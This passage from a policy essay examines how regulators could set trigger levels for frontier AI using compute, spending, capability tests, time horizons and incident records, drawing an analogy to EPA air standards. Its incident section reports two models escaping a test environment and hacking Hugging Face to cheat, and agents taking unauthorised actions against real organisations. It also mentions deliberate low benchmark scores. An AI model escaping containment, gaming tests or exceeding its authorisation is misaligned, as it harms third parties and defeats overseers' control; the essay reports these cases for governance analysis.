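Developers can also avoid much of the training compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens written by a larger model. Training takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. If the larger model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, generating the text takes about 2 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

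The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to produce such synthetic data towards the total. Even with that included, the small model's total is about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the level for systemic risk. The model may keep the skill that worries a regulator, even though it won't match its teacher at everything. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which included any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

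Further training after the first stage raises a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although it typically used only about 1 per cent as much compute as the first stage. They would leave later training out of the total because many companies adapt the same model and nobody could keep remeasuring it. The EU and California count at least some later training. Since Heim and Koessler wrote, leading developers have greatly expanded the later stages, which strengthens the case for counting them.

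A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it compute for longer, either by writing out more reasoning before it answers or by trying a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5 per cent of attempts, and its user can easily tell when an attempt has worked. With 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, all 60 attempts need about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of 10²⁵.

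Ansari found that the AI Act, Biden's order and the British government's voluntary approach set no duties for compute used to run a model. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers once might take only 10²⁴ when it can try repeatedly and reason at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and extra attempts help less when nobody can check the answers. But a trigger level that counts only training compute will miss at least some models that gain capabilities this way.

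Regulators would find it hard to also count the computing used to run a model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Very heavy use would still require large computing centres, which a government could watch more easily. Monitoring ordinary use would mean looking at what individual customers ask of a model, which is far more intrusive than asking a developer about one training run.

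### A change in hazard without a change in compute

A developer can also change how dangerous a model is by changing its training data. Suppose a company trains two versions of a model with the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens, but for the second version it replaces all material about cyberattacks with other text. The first version might then break into 18 of 20 simulated company networks, and the second into 12.

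The two versions have the same training compute, so they fall on the same side of any compute level. A law based only on compute would treat the company the same whether it took the material out or put more in.

The scores are invented, so they don't show how large the difference would be in practice. A capable model might derive some attacks from general programming knowledge, and anyone able to train the second version further might add what the company left out.

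### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these weaknesses and still think compute is the best available way to decide which models a regulator should look at first. They argue that a trigger needs a measure that is easy to apply and available early, which for now rules out test results and user numbers. Compute is also roughly proportional to cost, so a high level exempts universities and small companies.

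Outsiders can in principle check training compute, because large training runs need many specialised chips and the companies that rent them out keep billing records. But regulators still depend on the developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent way to verify them. In November 2026 a group of civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build that capacity, according to Uuk.

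On this view, crossing the level should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator might impose some precautions straight away, but it should lift them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules, such as those on discrimination or medical devices, to apply regardless of compute, so that small models do not escape regulation altogether.

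The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute levels in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is poorly understood and keeps changing, and pointed to small models that outperform much larger older ones. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari summarises her as arguing that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objected that the levels ignore what developers can do with a model after training.

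Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real difficulties but misjudges what the levels are for. A compute level that catches some harmless models is still useful, because their developers only have to submit a notification and run some tests. This reply works well for harmless models that reach the level, but less well for dangerous models that never reach it, because those don't get tested. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning all make such models more likely over time.

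Frontier developers still train the largest models, and new dangerous abilities will probably appear in those models first. A compute level can therefore give a regulator early warning, even if it misses the smaller models that acquire the same abilities a year or two later. For that purpose, the level should rise as the largest models grow. The regulator would then need another way to cover models below the level, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP.

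Compute's weaknesses as a predictor of harm matter much more if a government uses it to set a limit. Barnett considers an international agreement that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, to stop anyone from building a catastrophically dangerous model. A model trained with slightly less compute than the limit would be lawful whatever it could do. States would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and Barnett expects that they would also have to restrict some AI research to keep it effective. A trigger level can be much less accurate, because a company that crosses it only has to answer questions.

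### Triggers based on the company

Some critics would regulate companies rather than individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules would apply to companies that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They would cover everything such a company did, including its use of models internally.

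A spending test avoids several problems with a compute test. A company that moves money from training to longer reasoning, or from large models to distilled ones, stays above the trigger level. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which training runs belong to which model. It could also examine things that no model-by-model rule covers, such as whether the company protects its models from theft and who can overrule its safety staff.

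*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for auditing companies as a whole. It argues that risk arises from the combination of AI systems, computing hardware and management, so an inspector who tests one model by itself may reach the wrong conclusion about the company. A model can do harm without going on sale, for example if someone steals it. The paper also defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with progress automatically, but it depends on comparing performance, which is harder than counting operations.

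American policy has moved partly in this direction. California and New York both reserve their heaviest duties for companies that pass $500 million in revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California counts affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the duties by splitting up. The White House has gone further and told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report.

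A company-based trigger can miss a small company with a dangerous model. A start-up that spends $20 million on distilling a frontier model, or on a specialised model for designing viruses, would be far below a $1 billion spending threshold, while a large company that spends heavily on harmless products could be above it. An expert group that advised Newsom in 2025 was sceptical of triggers based only on a developer's general characteristics because small companies can build highly capable models.

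There is also no known level of spending at which harm begins. A regulator could defend Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold because it would cover a manageable number of large developers, but no study connects that amount to a probability of disaster. The regulator would still have to test a developer's models to find out whether they can do serious damage.

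## Capability tests and incident reports as evidence for a trigger level

Training compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do, so developers and governments also run tests. These can show that a model has an ability people already worry about, such as breaking into a company's network, but not how much ability it takes to cause serious harm. Records of past AI incidents are too sparse and uneven to show this either.

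### A threshold for hacking ability

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which the top rating for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches that rating if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

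The definition contains no numbers. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many", what makes a target well defended, and how often the model must succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced some of the best evidence on this threshold. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented research company. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak route for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

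AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the results relate to the part of the Critical definition about new attacks on a well-defended target. A test on a single simulated network can't show whether the models could find flaws in many real critical systems.

Some test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Other conditions may have made the task harder, since the models had no internet access and the network had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways to break in. AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

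OpenAI did not wait for this test. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold, and it delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical and released it anyway, with tighter limits on hacking help and a less restricted version for vetted security specialists. The threshold therefore works as a trigger level. OpenAI took precautions while the evidence was uncertain, whereas the benzene decision required a regulator to show a significant risk first.

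### Working back from an acceptable risk

A capability threshold describes only the model, while a risk threshold also depends on who can get the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how good the defences are. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest using an acceptable risk to help choose the capability threshold. A company or regulator would state the acceptable risk, map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

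Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. Each year 200 criminal groups would use the model to attack a well-defended network, and one successful break-in in 10,000 would cause damage on that scale. If the model succeeds in a share p of attempts, the added yearly probability is about

200 × p × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.02p

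This reaches one in 1,000 when p is 5 per cent, so the regulator could set the capability threshold at a 5 per cent success rate on a test network that resembles the real ones. But an analyst could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about the number of groups. The threshold would be 0.5 per cent with 2,000 groups and 50 per cent with 20.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to rely on alone. There is little data from past incidents, so analysts have to use risk models and expert opinion. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. They observed in 2024 that companies had mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale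 harm, and had paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability varies across industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Someone would also have to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. If a company may discount risks that its rivals' future models would create anyway, every company can justify a reckless release by expecting the others to be reckless.

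### A cut-off taken from another model

The EU's AI Act has a capability test underlying its compute level. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a way to measure this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the Commission has not endorsed it.

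Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the results of 33 models on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. They combined the four results by principal component analysis, which puts the results on a common scale and finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured 69 per cent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability.

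To get a model's score, the regulator writes each of the four benchmark results as a fraction from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its benchmark's weight in the formula, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows this calculation for an invented model.

| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
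| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The products add up to 6.57, so the invented model's score is 6.57 − 5.25 = 1.32.

The regulator sets the threshold by picking an existing model as a reference, because the formula doesn't determine what score is high enough to matter. Every model that scores at least as well as the reference counts as having high-impact capabilities. The table shows how many of the 33 models this would cover with different reference models.

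| Reference model | Cut-off score | Models covered, of 33 | Invented model (1.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 11 | Covered |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | Covered |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 4 | Not covered |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | Not covered |

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration and thought that a stronger model would be more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice of model to the regulator, based on "legal, policy, and risk considerations". The scores give no reason to prefer GPT-4o. The next model down, Mistral Large, scored 0.94 and would have matched GPT-4o with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

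The regulator also has to choose the benchmarks. The ranking of models barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues left out any one of their four benchmarks, which suggests that the choice matters little for measuring general capability. It would matter more for measuring a specific danger, because a model can be good at mathematics and programming without knowing how to grow a virus. Hobbhahn and colleagues say their proposal does not address whether the method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

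Poor testing can also produce a badly wrong score. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept reaching its text limit before giving an answer. To save money, the proposal would exempt any model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the remaining tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50 per cent in the faulty run, so it would have been exempt. A company might also produce a low score on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for its reputation to discourage this, and would let the regulator's results override the company's if the regulator's were much higher.

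They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. As with a compute level that follows the leading models, the rising cut-off would release older models from oversight even though they were as dangerous as before. To track a fixed level of danger, a regulator would have to keep the same reference model.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes. For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of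 success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task time ÷ time horizon)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours and b is 1. It succeeds at 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks, and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. A trigger level stated as a time horizon therefore has to specify a success rate. A 50 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but far too low for someone who gets one chance. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

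Time horizons have risen smoothly, with no bend to mark where danger begins. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A regulator could set a trigger level at 10, 20 or 40 hours, with no more scientific support for one than for another.

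Whether a model crossed a legal level stated in hours would also depend on which tasks METR used. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026), although the models had not changed. A rise of 55 per cent would take a model from 2 hours to 3.1 hours, past a trigger level of 2.5 hours.

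The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Such an error would matter less for timing than its size suggests, because horizons grow fast. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

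The trend's smoothness also depends partly on measuring difficulty in human hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady trend in hours need not mean steady progress in ability.

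Forecasts of AI hacking ability have already needed a large correction. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons on hacking tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

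### A sudden step on one network

The results on Zero Energy show a jump rather than a smooth trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Someone who had only this test might conclude that a dangerous ability appeared all at once between the two models.

Other tests of the same two models show a more gradual change. The security company Irregular tested them on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a complete attack. The table combines Irregular's results, from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, with AISI's.

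| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy but was already capable of serious attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real systems. A regulator would have been wrong to treat the zero as a sign of safety.

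Part of the sharpness comes from counting only complete successes. On an easier AISI network with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The step counts show steady progress that a pass-or-fail result would not show. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have come close on Zero Energy. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger text allowance or different instructions.

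Sudden steps on individual tasks can produce a smooth overall trend. A model may fail a particular task almost every time until it acquires one missing skill, and then succeed almost every time. Different tasks need different skills, so the average over hundreds of tasks rises gradually. Similarly, total deaths rose in a straight line in the invented population, even though each person had their own threshold for pollution.

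A particular dangerous ability may therefore arrive quickly even if average performance rises smoothly. If b is 1 in the time-horizon formula, a model's horizon has to grow 361-fold before its success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 5 to 95 per cent. At the current rate that would take about two and a half years, yet the change on Zero Energy took one generation of models. A regulator worried about attacks on power companies should give more weight to results on networks like theirs than to the average.

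But a step on one network doesn't establish a general threshold for harm, because where the step appears depends on the network's difficulty as well as the model's ability. AISI would probably have seen the step at an earlier model if Zero Energy had been easier, and it says it cannot put a precise number on the network's difficulty.

### From test results to harm by people

Most tests measure what a model does on its own, but many of the feared harms require a person to act on its advice. The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together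 represented the work of producing a virus.

In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the pooled data, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

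The trial does not support the view that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent virologist. But it does not rule out substantial help, because only about nine people completed the core tasks and the upper end of the range is more than a doubling. Newer models may help more. A trial takes months to organise and run, so its results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

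Tests can also overstate what models do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is probably smaller for hacking than for research, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. In METR's latest tests, models did worst where success was a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

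### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

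Acting on a forecast can put safeguards in place sooner. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a company that waits for a test result may have been using a dangerous model for weeks before its safeguards are ready. However, outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR had access to internal data when it examined the speed-up at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other developers. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

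Another company with the same data could have expected slower progress and declared itself below the threshold. A regulator could reduce this freedom by specifying the forecast. For example, a rule could apply once a published trend would take a model's successors past a 40-hour time horizon within six months. The duties would then begin at a time horizon of about 13 hours if the doubling time were 3.6 months, or about 24 hours if it were 8 months. The rule would be easier to check than a company's private expectation, but it would depend heavily on the estimated trend, and 40 hours would still be a policy choice.

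### Incident records

Records of actual harm would be the closest equivalent to the death records behind the particle limit. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database consist mostly of press reports, so they contain the events that journalists noticed and someone submitted. Legally required reports cover fewer kinds of event. California's law requires developers to report an incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use. It doesn't require them to report how many times people used the model without incident.

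*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. This is the best-known incident so far. It proved that such an escape is possible, but we can't estimate from it how often to expect one, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without an escape.

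One incident in the same month does have a denominator, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. AISI was testing AI agents, which are models that can use software and act on their own. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. That is 8 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14 per cent. OpenAI reports 19 events from the same evaluation, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Both totals can be correct, since one run may contain several events, but a database that mixed runs with events would be misleading.

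Even this figure applies to very unusual conditions. AISI had turned off some safety filters, given the agents open access to the internet and told them to hack. The 8 per cent figure also combines several models, so it can't show how the rate changes with capability unless AISI reports how many of the 122 runs each model had.

Incident counts can mislead without data on how much the models were used. In an invented example, a regulator receives 12 incident reports about models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 3 about smaller models. If people used the larger models for a billion tasks and the smaller ones for 100 million, the reported rates are 12 and 30 incidents per billion tasks, so the smaller models look worse despite having fewer reports. If developers of large models report half of their incidents and developers of small models report a tenth, the true rates are 24 and 300. The regulator can't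 calculate these rates because it doesn't know how much the models were used or what share of incidents went unreported.

The events that matter most are also the rarest. If 33 models are on the market for a year and none causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk could still be as high as 9 per cent per model, because at that level there is about a 4 per cent chance (0.91³³) that none of the 33 would cause one. To rule out a risk above one in a million with similar confidence, a regulator would need about 3 million model-years without a catastrophe. By comparison, the Medicare study by Di and colleagues used data on 22.6 million deaths and an estimate of every person's exposure. Particle researchers can also combine decades of data, whereas incident reports from 2024 describe models that few people still use.

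Even if every incident were reported, researchers would need to agree on a measure to use in place of concentration before they could draw a curve like the one for particles. Training compute and benchmark scores are properties of a model, but the number of people it harms also depends on how widely people use it, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets defend themselves. These last three change from month to month, often because of an earlier incident.

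Incident reports are more useful for checking the individual steps in a risk estimate. In the calculation with 200 criminal groups, for example, reports could show how many groups were using AI models to attack networks and how often they got in. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm for this purpose, because these are more common than catastrophes.

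A serious incident can also trigger duties directly. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors review a company again after one, in addition to regular inspections, because an earlier assessment may no longer hold. AISI similarly paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening control of internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

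## The EPA procedure applied to an AI trigger level

EPA measures exposure in a fixed unit, finds the lowest mean exposure among studies in which researchers report harm, and sets the limit somewhat below it. Independent advisers comment, and EPA publishes its reasons and later reviews the limit. A regulator could try the same steps on a trigger level for AI even though nobody can draw a curve relating training compute to harm, because EPA did not rely only on a curve to set its limit.

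Writers have already compared AI with pollution, but more loosely than this section does. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* likens AI to PFAS, industrial chemicals that had spread into water supplies and people's blood before public research identified the harm. It also cites Jonathan Zittrain's comparison with asbestos, which is useful, hidden everywhere and hard to clean up. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the debate over AI with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer. Heim and Koessler say that a compute level below the leading models would create a "margin of safety", a phrase the Clean Air Act also uses. The step-by-step transfer below is a new thought experiment with invented inputs.

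### A stable unit

A microgram of fine particles probably did about as much damage in 1997 as it does now, although the mix of particles has changed. Developers, however, get more capability out of each floating-point operation every year, so a trigger level fixed in FLOP corresponds to an increasingly capable model.

The United States had this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of computers that could perform more than a set number of operations a second. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary commercial machines soon passed the level, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

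California's legislature tried to account for better algorithms in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have covered models that reached the same performance with less compute, but someone would have had to choose the benchmarks. The final version dropped that test and instead exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

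### A measured response

EPA's studies count deaths. An AI regulator has no such count for each amount of compute, so it would have to use a test result, such as whether a model can break into at least half of a set of simulated company networks. The test measures a hazard, meaning something the model could do, but does not measure how often people suffer from it.

This puts the trigger level two steps away from harm. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on layers of proxies easily stop serving their purpose. The regulator can still follow the procedure with the substitute, but it can't claim, as EPA can, that people have died at the level where the procedure starts.

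### The lowest level with confident evidence

Suppose a regulator tests every model it can get, and the smallest one that passes the hacking test took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That figure corresponds to the lowest study mean.

This figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from one model, whereas a study mean summarises the exposure of thousands or millions of people. It also depends on which models testers examine. They spend most of their effort on the leading models, so they could easily miss a smaller one with the same ability. Particle research has a similar weakness, since the lowest study mean cannot fall until somebody studies people in cleaner air.

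The regulator also has to know how much compute each model used. Almost none of the past year's leading models has a public compute estimate, so outsiders probably can't match AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra to an amount of compute. A regulator could require developers to report the figure confidentially, but that rule would need a trigger level of its own, which the regulator would have to set before it had the evidence to choose one properly.

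### A step below, and how long it lasts

EPA set its limit about 7 per cent below the lowest study mean in 2012 and about 3 per cent below it in 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a gap of 3 per cent would last ten days and a gap of 7 per cent would last 24. An AI regulator needs a much larger step, and its size depends mainly on how long the level has to last:

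starting level = compute at which the hazard was shown ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(years the level must last)

With the invented hazard at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and threefold annual gains, a level meant to last two years must start at 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A level meant to last five years must start at 5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3⁵, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for two other rates. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives the slowest rate, with algorithmic efficiency often doubling every 16 months, or rising about 1.7-fold a year. The numbers of models are rough interpolations between Epoch AI's counts from around mid-2025, which were two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 above 10²⁵ and at least 324 above 10²³. Today's totals would be higher.

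| Efficiency gain per year | Level to last two years (FLOP) | Models above it | Level to last five years (FLOP) | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | About 15 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 55 |
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | About 45 | 2 × 10²³ | About 225 |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10²³ | About 145 | 5 × 10²⁰ | Far more than 324 |

Only about five models were above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With threefold gains, a two-year level covers about nine times as many models, and a five-year level about 45 times as many. With tenfold gains, one chip achieving 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could reach the five-year level in two weeks, and a regulator could not keep track of everyone who owns such a chip.

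If the assumptions are right, most of the extra models are harmless at first. On the day the two-year level takes effect, a model just above it has only a ninth of the compute that the hacking ability requires. Two years later the level matches the compute required, and after that it is too high. A regulator could avoid covering the extra models too early by lowering the level each year on a published schedule, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ and then to 5.6 × 10²⁴. Developers would know the numbers in advance, but the schedule would still depend on a guess about efficiency.

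The ninefold step also serves a different purpose from EPA's margin. EPA leaves a gap because it may have underestimated the harm that particles do now. In the example, the whole gap is needed for expected progress, which leaves no allowance for the possibility that a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was already dangerous and nobody had tested it. A margin in EPA's sense would require an additional step.

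Heim and Koessler write that a regulator could leave a buffer of about a factor of ten, because developers may later find better ways to improve a model after its main training run. Applying that buffer to the two-year level would lower it to 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cover about 140 models. If the threefold rate already included such improvements, the regulator would be counting some of them twice.

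### Independent advice

CASAC's independence is limited because EPA chooses its members. The D.C. Circuit noted that only two people served on it for both the 2020 and 2024 decisions.

The EU's nearest equivalent is a much newer scientific panel, whose 60 members the European Commission announced on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers, and must publish a declaration of interests. The Commission's list includes Yoshua Bengio; Marius Hobbhahn, who proposed the benchmark formula for high-impact capabilities; and Miles Brundage, who proposed auditing whole companies.

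Unlike CASAC, which has no reason to act on a single factory, the panel can act on a single model. It can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that the office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel also held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, and about AI systems that improve themselves.

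The panel has a weaker role in choosing the compute level. It advises on how to classify models, but its listed tasks don't include recommending a level at fixed intervals. CASAC, by contrast, must review the air standards every five years and recommend any changes it thinks appropriate.

### Reasons and scheduled review

Giving reasons is the step that transfers best. The courts let EPA set a limit without naming a safe level as long as it explains its choice, and an AI regulator could meet a similar requirement. In the worked example, the regulator would publish the test, the smallest model that passed, the assumed rate of progress and the number of models covered. Anyone who thought the rate was 1.7-fold instead of threefold could recalculate the trigger level and argue for the new one.

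The regulator could also defend the choice of two years, because the level has to last until the next review can change it, and a yearly review followed by a year of lawmaking gives two years. This answers part of the D.C. Circuit's 1999 objection to EPA, because the size of the step follows from a stated rule. The rule doesn't determine how much hacking ability is too much, so the regulator would have to justify that choice separately.

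The three systems review their numbers in different ways.

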